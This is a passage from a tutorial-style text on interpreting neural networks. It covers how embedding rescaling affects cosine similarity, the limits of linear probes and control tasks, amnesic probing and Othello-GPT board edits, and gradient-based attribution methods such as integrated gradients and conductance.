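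Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, proves the same point for any layer followed by a linear one. Cain also measured the effect in trained image classifiers, using the last hidden layer rather than token embeddings. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one such change moved the cosine between two representations by 0.13 on average while every classification stayed the same. About 1.6 of every ten nearest neighbours changed, which is enough to affect a claim that rests on a list of neighbours. Cain reports this as about 28%, which is one minus the Jaccard overlap (the number of neighbours the two lists share, divided by the number that appear on either list).

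### What survives the rescaling

Some distances don't depend on A. If we compare two tokens after H has acted on them, A cancels:

‖H_p A⁻¹(A c_i − A c_j)‖ = ‖H_p(c_i − c_j)‖

For the subject position of the practice network, H turns the embedding (s, 3g) into (5s, 5s, 0, s), one number for each hidden unit. In both versions of the table, "dogs" is then 14.3 from "dog" and 0 from "fences", which describes much better how the network treats them. Each position has its own distances. At the position of the nearer noun, every distance is 0 because only the shortcut reads that noun. Similarly, two letters in the names model might be nearly interchangeable three places before the prediction but very different immediately before it.

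These distances still don't measure the effect on the output. The fourth hidden unit contributes to the 14.3 even though its output weight is zero, and the distance doesn't account for tanh flattening large sums.

Multiplying the embeddings by an invertible matrix preserves some features of their layout, because it keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. It can flatten the circle of months into an ellipse, but the months stay in the same order around it. If a straight line separates the vowels from the consonants before the multiplication, one will still separate them afterward. The claim that the months form a loop in calendar order is therefore safer than the claim that the cosine of May and June is 0.8, since the multiplication can change the cosine.

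### Does training choose one scale?

Training always produces one particular table, and the training method may favor that table over others that give the same predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied this in recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* In these systems, a user's predicted interest in an item is the dot product of two embeddings, so doubling one coordinate for all users and halving it for all items changes no prediction. Whether training favors one of these equivalent versions depends on the penalty it places on large numbers.

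If the penalty applies to the products of the two tables, as in one common method, such a rescaling doesn't change it, so the cosines are arbitrary. When there are as many coordinates as items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each table separately, the tables can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change the cosines, so they are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

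Both situations occur among small language models. Bengio and colleagues penalised the weights and the embeddings, which resembles the second case. In a passage that *makemore MLP* reproduces, they note that penalising only H and W could in theory shrink those weights towards zero while the embeddings grew without limit, although they never observed this. The names model in that notebook has no penalty. Its loss is the same for every choice of A, so the cosines partly reflect the random starting weights and the path that training took.

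A penalty on the embeddings also shrinks coordinates that the network doesn't use. If we trained the practice network further with such a penalty, the coordinate for living and non-living would shrink to zero, because the rest of the network doesn't use it and nothing would counteract the penalty. Large variance is therefore somewhat better evidence that a model uses a coordinate if the model was trained with this kind of penalty.

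*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem is the training, not the cosine. It argues that requiring every embedding to have length 1 throughout training removes the ambiguity, because stretching a coordinate would change the lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 afterwards doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed the angles. Fixing the lengths during training is reasonable advice for large vocabularies, but the proof contains an error. The practice network is a counterexample, since its four embeddings all have length √10 before and after the rescaling in the table above, but the cosines change sign.

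Comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns shows whether the rule is strong enough to fix the cosines. The rule gives one equation per token, and the unknowns are the m(m + 1)/2 independent entries of AᵀA, where each embedding has m numbers. The names model has 27 equations for 55 unknowns, so its cosines could vary even with all lengths fixed. A vocabulary of 17,964 words with 100 numbers each gives 17,964 equations for only 5,050 unknowns, so the rule would normally allow only rotations.

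### Does the model use the arrangement?

In the practice network, we can test directly whether the network uses a direction by changing the subject's embedding and computing y. Changing "dogs" from (1, 3) to (1, −3) moves it along the direction with 90% of the variance and has no effect on y. Changing it to (−1, 3) instead moves it along the direction with 10% of the variance and takes y from about 8 to about −8. Finding out which directions a trained model uses takes more work.

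In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 contain patterns that repeat every T numbers. They found peaks at T = 2, 5 and 10 in every model they tested, including transformers, recurrent networks and word2vec. The same peaks appear if we replace each embedding with the number's frequency in the training text, which involves no model. So the peaks alone don't show that a model has learned something about arithmetic, although earlier work had taken them as a sign of this.

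They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a number's embedding the remainder when that number is divided by T. For T = 10 the remainder is the last digit, and guessing is right 10% of the time. The four models below learned from the same 10 billion tokens of text. The accuracies are converted from the chance-corrected scores that Fu and colleagues report.

| Model | Peak at period 10? | Last digit predicted correctly |
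|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 87% |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recurrent network with a linear update) | yes | 80% |
| word2vec | yes | 36% |
| LSTM | yes | about 10% |

The LSTM had a stronger pattern at period 10 than the transformer. Such a pattern shows only that the *average* embedding of numbers ending in 3 differs from the average for numbers ending in 4. The last digit can be read off only if the ten groups, one for each last digit, are also separate. In the LSTM, the numbers within each group were so spread out that the groups overlapped. The LSTM did much better after Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

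Changing the training text separated the two properties again. Replacing every number in the text with a random one, drawn according to the overall frequencies, preserved the transformer's peaks but reduced the probe to chance. Exchanging the numbers of one passage for those of another, which kept the order of the numbers but not their connection to the surrounding words, lowered the chance-corrected score from 85 to 29 out of 100. The peaks therefore depend only on the frequencies of the numbers, while separate groups also depend on the contexts in which the numbers appear.

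Even in the transformer, this shows only that the last digit is available, not that anything depends on it. Fu and colleagues report that the normally trained model later learned long addition faster than the one trained on randomised numbers. But the second model couldn't learn anything about numbers from its training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the periodic patterns.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, start from the premise that a model need not use the directions and similarities we find in it. Their experiments on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters suggest that a model can use one aspect of a vector and not another. In the later layers, the angle between two representations tracked how similar the model's next-token predictions were, and interventions there could change which token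 the model predicted. The lengths of the representations also varied, but this had little to do with the predictions, partly because these models rescale the final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. The 2003 model has no such step, so we can't assume that length is irrelevant there.

An experiment called manifold steering gives the strongest evidence that a model's geometry can matter. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which formed a loop in the order of the week. Then they replaced the model's activation with points along two paths from one day to another, one following the curve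 and the other a straight line, and recorded the predictions at 50 points on each path.

Along the curve, the probability moved from day to day in calendar order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day. The seasons example shows why a straight line can fail, since the line from spring to autumn passes through (0, 0), the average of all four seasons and the position of none of them. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the predictions strayed from those the model makes without intervention. For weekdays the figure was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. Letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which form open curves, gave similar ratios.

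They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a series of natural-looking predictions and searching for activations that would produce them. The search did not use the curve, yet the activations it found followed the curve more closely than the straight line did. For weekdays, their match to the curve had an R² of 0.77 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

This evidence is causal and doesn't have the weakness of cosines. If we applied a matrix A to the activations and undid it in the next weights, the curve would change shape, but setting the activation to the corresponding points would give exactly the same predictions. However, the evidence supports a fairly narrow claim. Points on the curve are close to activations that occur in normal use, so it isn't surprising that they lead to normal predictions. Layer 28 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, where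 the answer is largely settled. The experiment shows that the model's output depends on where the activation lies relative to the loop, but it doesn't show that the model finds the answer by moving around the loop. It also doesn't test the input embeddings.

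## What follows if a property can be read off the hidden layer?

Fu and colleagues' probes for the last digit of a number used a single embedding as input, but researchers more often train probes on hidden activations. Hidden activations depend on the whole context, so they can carry properties that no single token has, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, or the position in a board game. As with the last digit, a successful probe shows only that the property can be decoded.

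### Training and scoring a linear probe

1. Freeze the network, run it on many labelled inputs, and store the hidden activations h for each input with its label.
2. Set some of the inputs aside.
3. On the rest, fit a matrix A and offsets b so that softmax(Ah + b) gives a high probability to the correct label. For a yes-or-no property this reduces to 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))), where w has one weight per hidden unit and so defines a direction.
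4. Report the share of the set-aside inputs that the probe labels correctly, next to the share we'd get by always guessing the most common label.

These steps don't use the network's output weights U. Deleting U would leave every probe score unchanged, so we can't tell from the scores whether the output depends on the property.

The practice network gives the following results for the best possible linear probe.

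| Probe reads | Property | Accuracy | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Subject's number | 100% | h1 has a large effect |
| h4 | Subject's number | 100% | h4 has no effect |
| All four units | Living or non-living | 50% | The property has no effect |
| All four units | Nearer noun's number | 50% | The property shifts y by 0.2 |

The probe can't distinguish h1 from h4, whose output weight is zero. In trained LSTMs too, the subject's number can be decoded from units that ablation doesn't identify as important. In the last row, the nearer noun's number is absent from the hidden layer but still reaches the output through the shortcut. So a failed probe rules out only the route through the layer it reads, and only if a more flexible probe would also fail.

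### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn some of what we credit to the network. If a layer preserves the identity of every word, a large enough probe can memorise which words are nouns. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a control task with meaningless labels. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

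They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000 hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the meaningless one. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to recognise there.

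We can work out selectivity by hand for the practice network by giving each of the four subjects "dogs", "dog", "fences" and "fence" a random label, A or B. The hidden layer is identical for "dogs" and "fences", so a probe gets both right if they have the same label and only one right otherwise. The same is true of "dog" and "fence". The average accuracy on the control task is therefore 75%, and the selectivity is 100 − 75 = 25 points. In the embeddings, a straight line can separate the A words from the B words for 14 of the 16 possible labellings and gets three of the four words right for the other two, so the average accuracy is 96.9%. The selectivity of the embeddings is only 3.1 points because they still distinguish living from non-living things.

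But a probe that reads only h4 scores 25, the same as one that reads only h1. Selectivity helps show whether the probe memorised the answers, but not whether the network uses the property. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is acceptable if "encodes" means only "makes easy to decode".

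The choice of control task also matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, so the best solution to the control task is pure memorisation. More recently, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts its controls to a suspected shortcut. Its probes predict whether an intervention with a given hidden state will succeed. Interventions with states from early in the model's written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore assigns a random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity against the second control was positive for all 50 main probes.

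Another approach is to ask how well we could predict the property without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this score the floor and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling, and reports

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's examples is a set of published probes that predict the coordinates of places from a language model's activations. For places around the world, predictions from the spelling of the name alone have an R² of 0.61, and the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reaches 0.88. The probe closes about 70% of the gap between spelling and a perfect score of 1. For places in New York City, spelling gives 0.33, partly because many names contain a borough or a number, and the same model's probe gives only 0.22. Since the probe does worse than spelling alone, its score isn't even weak evidence that the model has a map of the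 city.

### Decodable although training never needed it

If a network carried only information that helps with its task, being able to decode a property from its hidden layer would be fair evidence that the network uses that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks carry only such information. They used a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the answer. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense.

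A probe identified tense from an LSTM that averages its hidden activations with 82.8% accuracy when tense was useless in training and 82.9% when it was useful. Guessing would give 50%. For the subject's number, the accuracies were 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from word embeddings that another model had learned beforehand. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the accuracy for tense fell to about 63% and 64%. The probe still did better than guessing, and its accuracy was still almost the same whether or not tense had been useful.

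They also built an artificial task of checking whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. As they reduced the LSTM from 600 hidden units to 10, its accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the probe's accuracy fell. Decodability may therefore be somewhat better evidence of use in a small network, which has less room for irrelevant information. It is still weak evidence, because even the practice network stores a number it never uses in one of its four units.

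### Removing the decoded direction

To find out whether the output depends on a decoded property, we can remove the property from the activations and let the network continue. If the probe's direction is w, we replace h with

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Then w · h′ = 0 on every input, so the probe always gives the same answer.

In the practice network, a linear probe with a small penalty on large weights spreads its weight over every informative unit, giving w proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0.76). Removing this direction sets h1, h2 and h4 to zero. This reduces y to about 0.1 s2, so the verb agrees with the nearer noun and is right half the time. We would correctly conclude that the network uses the subject's number. But an equally accurate probe might put all its weight on h4. Removing that direction would leave y unchanged, and we would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the subject.

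In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating the removal. They train a probe, remove the directions it uses, train a new probe on what remains, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. In the practice network, the second probe would find h1 and h2.

Removing anything from a layer can do damage, so they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. For example, in the practice network, removing one random direction out of four changes y, on average, from 8 to 3 for a plural subject and from −8 to −9 for a singular one, whether or not the direction has much to do with grammatical number.

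They applied the method to the final layer of BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT initially predicted 57 to 58% of the hidden words correctly. The table gives the results for five of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct after random removal | Words correct after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
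| Part of speech (12 classes) | 84.4% | 31.8% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of named entity | 90.7% | 86.1% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 11.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The probes for part of speech and for the start of a phrase were about equally accurate. Removing part of speech reduced the model's accuracy by 21 points more than removing random directions did, while removing phrase starts reduced it by less than one point more. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate how important a property is to the model. The contrast between these two properties is better evidence for this than the near-zero correlation they also report between probe accuracy and importance, which is based on only six properties.

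The row for grammatical relations shows why the random control is needed. Removing these relations cut accuracy to 4.7%, but the method had to remove nearly the whole layer to get rid of them, and random removal did exactly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the properties that matter for word prediction, based on a version of the test in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. In that version, removing the relations cut accuracy from 94% to 7%, but random removal alone cut it to 12%, so the evidence that BERT depends on these relations is much weaker than the size of the fall suggests.

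The second control was to give the correct value of the removed property back to the model and retrain its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech, as it should if the removal had taken out little else, but only to 20% for grammatical relations.

The method has two limits that these controls don't fix. First, it removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's early layers, probes on later layers could recover much of it. Second, it also removes anything that correlates with the property, so a fall in accuracy might be due to the loss of a correlated property rather than the one we named.

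### Othello-GPT

We can also change a property's value instead of removing it and check whether the output changes to match. The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer of about 25 million parameters on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token is one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and the model received only the sequence of moves, with no board or rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the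 games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

The legal moves depend on the current colour of the discs, so the model might keep track of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but a probe with a hidden layer of its own was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. Such a probe might be computing the board from the moves by itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this caution about the result. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, so it can't compute the board from just any record of the moves. But this result doesn't show that the trained network uses the board.

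They therefore edited the board state that the probe decoded from the activations. They picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because later layers also draw on activations from before the edit. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

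With the edit, the model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 boards, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No legal game can reach those boards, so the model can't have memorised good answers for them from its training games. The drop in errors is causal evidence that what the probe reads affects the predicted moves.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this result depended on how the discs were labelled. Linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time when each disc was labelled "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, but only up to 75% of the time when the labels were black and white.

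A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then the product mt, where +1 means black. If m and t each have their own direction in the activations, the four combinations form the corners of a square, with the two black cases at opposite corners. A linear probe divides them with a straight line, so it can classify at most three of the four correctly, but a probe with one hidden layer can compute the product.

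Editing also became simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. The model then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, it averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often predicted all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the full board correctly. Editing the board representation still worked in this half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. They suspect that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves. So the edits show that the board representation affects the predictions, but not that it is necessary for them.

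### How the Othello result looks now

The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" has held up better than the original probes. Garg computed a baseline by labelling each square with the player who last placed a disc there, ignoring all later changes of colour. This baseline is right 80% of the time, so the linear black-and-white probe's 74% accuracy is no evidence that the model computes anything about the board. Garg's nonlinear probe closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, while the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92%.

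*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits in models trained on several variants of the game. Directions from a probe for one variant could edit the board in a second variant almost as well as the second variant's own directions, even when the two sets were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the probe found the direction the model uses, since other directions may work nearly as well.

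*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether such a board representation does everything we'd expect of a model of the game, by fine-tuning Othello models on small amounts of data from new tasks. If a model organised what it learned around the board, it should respond in the same way to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The models did this poorly, although nearly all the moves they had generated in Othello were legal.

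A decodable board can also have little influence on the moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for sequences of moves that would lead a game-playing model to predict an illegal move. Choosing sequences that confused the board probe was not an effective way to do this, and training the model together with a board probe barely reduced illegal predictions. When the model did predict an illegal move, the board that the probe decoded from its activations often showed that the move was illegal. This doesn't contradict the edits in Othello-GPT, because the link between probe and prediction has to be tested separately in each model.

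Training data may also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a finding by Vafa and colleagues about a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games. It could accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that near-perfect probe scores can coexist with memorised patterns. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, the nonlinear probe was wrong 9.4% of the time on their championship model and 1.7% of the time on their random-game model, so the board was also harder to decode from the more fragile kind of model.

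## What does the gradient at the input say about the use of context?

A probe on the hidden layer misses anything that reaches the output by another route, as the nearer noun's number does in the practice network. The input gradient covers every route. It is the rate at which an output changes as we move the embedding of one context token by a tiny amount, and backpropagation computes it for all context positions in a single pass. However, ranking earlier tokens by their gradients can give the wrong order of importance for a prediction. This happens with the two nouns in the practice network, and it can also happen in trained networks.

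### One vector for each context position

In the 2003 model of Bengio and colleagues, the logit of token i is

y_i = b_i + Σ_p W_ip · c_p + Σ_k U_ik h_k, where h_k = tanh(d_k + Σ_p H_kp · c_p)

Here c_p is the embedding at position p. W_ip is the part of row i of W that reads this position, and H_kp is the part of row k of H that reads it. A small change in c_p reaches the logit through the shortcut W and through every hidden unit. The chain rule multiplies the slopes along each route and adds up the routes. The slope of tanh at unit k is 1 − h_k², so

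∂y_i/∂c_p = W_ip + Σ_k U_ik (1 − h_k²) H_kp

This is a vector with as many numbers as an embedding. For each prediction, the names model has three such vectors of ten numbers, one for each character of context. (It has no shortcut, so the first term drops out.)

Only the factor 1 − h_k² depends on the text. At an activation of 0 the factor is 1, at 0.9 it is 0.19, and at 0.99 it is 0.02. A unit close to its limit therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient, even if its weights are large.

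We can also differentiate the log-probability of token i:

∂ ln P(i)/∂c_p = ∂y_i/∂c_p − Σ_j P(j) ∂y_j/∂c_p

The second term is the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. A change that raises every logit equally contributes to the gradient of a single logit, but it cancels out of the gradient of the log-probability because it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In the practice network it is 1 − P times the gradient of the log-odds, and 1 − P is about 0.0004. An average over many texts therefore mostly reflects the texts on which the model was unsure.

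### Sensitivity against distance

The length of the gradient, ‖∂y/∂c_p‖, is the fastest rate at which the output can change as c_p moves. If we compute it on N texts and average separately for each distance k from the prediction, we get a curve of sensitivity against distance:

S(k) = (1/N) Σ_texts ‖∂ ln P(correct token)/∂c at distance k‖

For the names model, the curve has three points and is exactly zero beyond them. The curve is more informative for a model with a long window, which could in principle use every position in that window equally.

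Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, computed curves of this kind for BERT, using 408 examples with an average length of 58 tokens. They measured how sensitive the hidden vector at each position was to each input token, then divided each value by the total to get that token's share. The nearest neighbours had the largest shares among the context tokens in every layer, although the shares of distant tokens grew in later layers. They infer that BERT learned to work locally, since nothing in its architecture favours nearby words. Computing the same curves for an untrained copy of BERT would help check this inference.

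Gradient length and usefulness can vary differently across positions in the context. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) measured both in two ordinary language models and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, each marked by a special mask token. The task was to infer a rule, such as "choose the adjective", from 10 relevant examples among 40 irrelevant ones. The diffusion models became steadily less accurate as the relevant examples moved away from the question. But in every model, the gradient lengths were high at both the start and the end of the context, forming a U.

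Piskorz and colleagues also added 50 unneeded mask tokens to the end of the prompt. In the base versions of both diffusion models, the average gradient length was about 50 times as large at these masks as at ordinary tokens. But extra masks affected the two models' accuracy very differently, when the effects should have been about equal if gradient length measured importance. They lowered LLaDA's accuracy by 23 percentage points, while about 20 of them lowered Dream's by only 6. Gradient length measures sensitivity to the worst possible small change, which need not resemble anything in the task.

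### Multiplying by the embedding

Gradient length has the same weakness as cosines. If we replace every embedding c with Ac and undo this in the weights, the gradient g becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀg, which generally has a different length. This can change the ranking of the positions. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0) at one position and (0, 2) at another. If we triple the first coordinate of every embedding and divide the second by three, the gradients become (1, 0) and (0, 6), and the second position now looks more important.

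The dot product g · c, known as gradient times input, doesn't have this problem, because A cancels. It also has a more useful meaning, as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if we shrank this embedding to zero. In a linear model, people commonly multiply a feature's coefficient by its value to measure its contribution, and g · c is the same product with the gradient in place of the coefficient.

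But gradient times input depends on where zero is, which is also arbitrary because the offsets can compensate for a shift in the embeddings. If we add (1, 3) to every embedding in the practice network, "fence" moves from (−1, −3) to (0, 0). Its contribution as the nearer noun then changes from −0.1 to 0.

The table also includes integrated gradients, a third measure, which compares the input with a chosen baseline.

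| Measure | Every embedding multiplied by A | Same list added to every embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | changes | stays the same |
| Gradient times input | stays the same | changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero vector as baseline | stays the same | changes |
| Integrated gradients, real token as baseline | stays the same | stays the same |

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a related property called affine scale invariance, which means that the attributions don't change if we shift and stretch the input and the baseline together and adjust the model to match. A zero-vector baseline fails in the second column because it stays at zero while the embeddings move.

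### Saturation

For "the dogs near the fence", the gradient of the practice network's log-odds has this length at the subject:

(4 + 4) × 5 × (1 − tanh²(5)) = 40 × 0.00018 = 0.0073

The gradient at the nearer noun has length 0.1, which is the weight of the shortcut. By this measure, the nearer noun is about 14 times as important as the subject, although the subject determines the verb and the nearer noun never does. Multiplying the gradients by the embeddings gives 0.0073 for the subject and −0.1 for the nearer noun, so ranking the nouns by absolute value gives the same wrong order.

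The error arises because the subject's number pushes tanh into its flat part, where a slightly more or less plural subject makes no difference. To see where the subject has its effect, we can scale its embedding by a factor α and raise α from 0 to 1.

| α | Contribution of the subject to y | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 31.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.1 |
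| 1 | 8.0 | 0.007 |

Three quarters of the effect has occurred by α = 0.2, and the gradient at the actual input describes only the last row. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simpler example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although changing x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

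Hidden units saturate most where the network relies most heavily on a token, because large weights push them towards their limits. A low gradient is therefore poor evidence that a token doesn't matter.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by adding up the gradients along the whole path. We choose a baseline context x′, with embeddings c′_p, and move in a straight line from it to the actual context x. The integrated gradient of position p is

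IG_p = (c_p − c′_p) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂c_p dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The attributions of all positions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline:

Σ_p IG_p = y(x) − y(x′)

This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, y changes at the rate Σ_p (c_p − c′_p) · ∂y/∂c_p, and integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change.

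With zero vectors as the baseline, the practice network's y is −0.001, so the two verbs are almost equally likely. For "the dogs near the fence", the subject's attribution is 8 tanh(5) = 7.999 and the nearer noun's is −0.1. They add up to 7.899, which is exactly y(x) − y(x′). The subject now ranks first by a wide margin, and the nearer noun's attribution is correctly negative, since "fence" favours the singular verb.

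A program replaces the integral with an average over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually gave an error below 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Their formula gives the subject in the practice network an attribution of 4.0 with 5 points, 7.0 with 20, 7.6 with 50 and 7.9 with 300. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the difference in output. If they don't, the program needs more points.

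One example in the paper that introduced the method is a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The attributions pointed to sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number. They also pointed to "charles" as a cue for a yes-or-no answer, which looks like an accident of the training data. Attribution is useful here because it raises a suspicion that anyone can test by putting another name into the question.

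Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the tokens. For example, for the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the path. Another method, which changes one variable at a time and averages over both orders, gives each variable half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients are the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable variables alike, but they admit that preferring one answer over the other in this example is somewhat subjective.

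Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because the methods measure different things, they can disagree even when each is computed correctly.

### In what sense a gradient is causal

The gradient g gives the true effect of a very small intervention on the input. Suppose we change the embedding at position p from c_p to c_p + εv, where v is any direction and ε is very small. The output then changes by ε(g · v), with an error that shrinks faster than ε. We leave every other embedding alone, so there is no confounder.

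No token has the embedding c_p + εv, so real text changes in jumps from one token to another. The gradient predicts the effect of a jump accurately only if the output is close to linear between the two embeddings. Replacing "dogs" with "dog" changes the first coordinate by −2, so the gradient predicts that y will change by −0.015. The actual change is −16, about 1,100 times as large. For the nearer noun, the gradient predicts a change of 0.2 when "fence" becomes "fences", which is exactly right because the shortcut is linear.

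Sarpong and Commey take a stricter view and class all gradient methods as associational, because the results become causal only under assumptions about how the data arise. Their caution is justified when the features describe something in the world. For example, raising a person's income may also change their debts, so a gradient that holds debts fixed won't predict the model's output for that person afterwards. Inside a network, however, we can change one embedding and hold the others fixed.

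Integrated gradients attributions sum to the exact effect of replacing the whole context with the baseline. If the baseline differs from the input at only one position, that position's attribution equals the effect of replacing it. But when several positions differ and interact, as in the example of the minimum, the individual attributions depend on the chosen path and need not equal the effect of any single replacement.

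### Conductance

The same idea works for hidden units. *How Important Is a Neuron?*, a 2018 paper that builds on integrated gradients, defines the conductance of a hidden unit as the part of the attribution that flows through it. Summed over all the inputs, this is

Cond_k = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_k)(dh_k/dα) dα

The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the unit, and the second is how fast the unit changes along the path. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) notes that conductance is equivalent to path integrated gradients with the hidden activations as the inputs. In the practice network, the conductances from the zero baseline are 4, 4, 0 and 0. The fourth unit gets 0 because its output weight is zero. The third adds 12 to y throughout, but it gets 0 because its activation never changes along the path, and conductance measures only contributions to the difference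 in y from the baseline.

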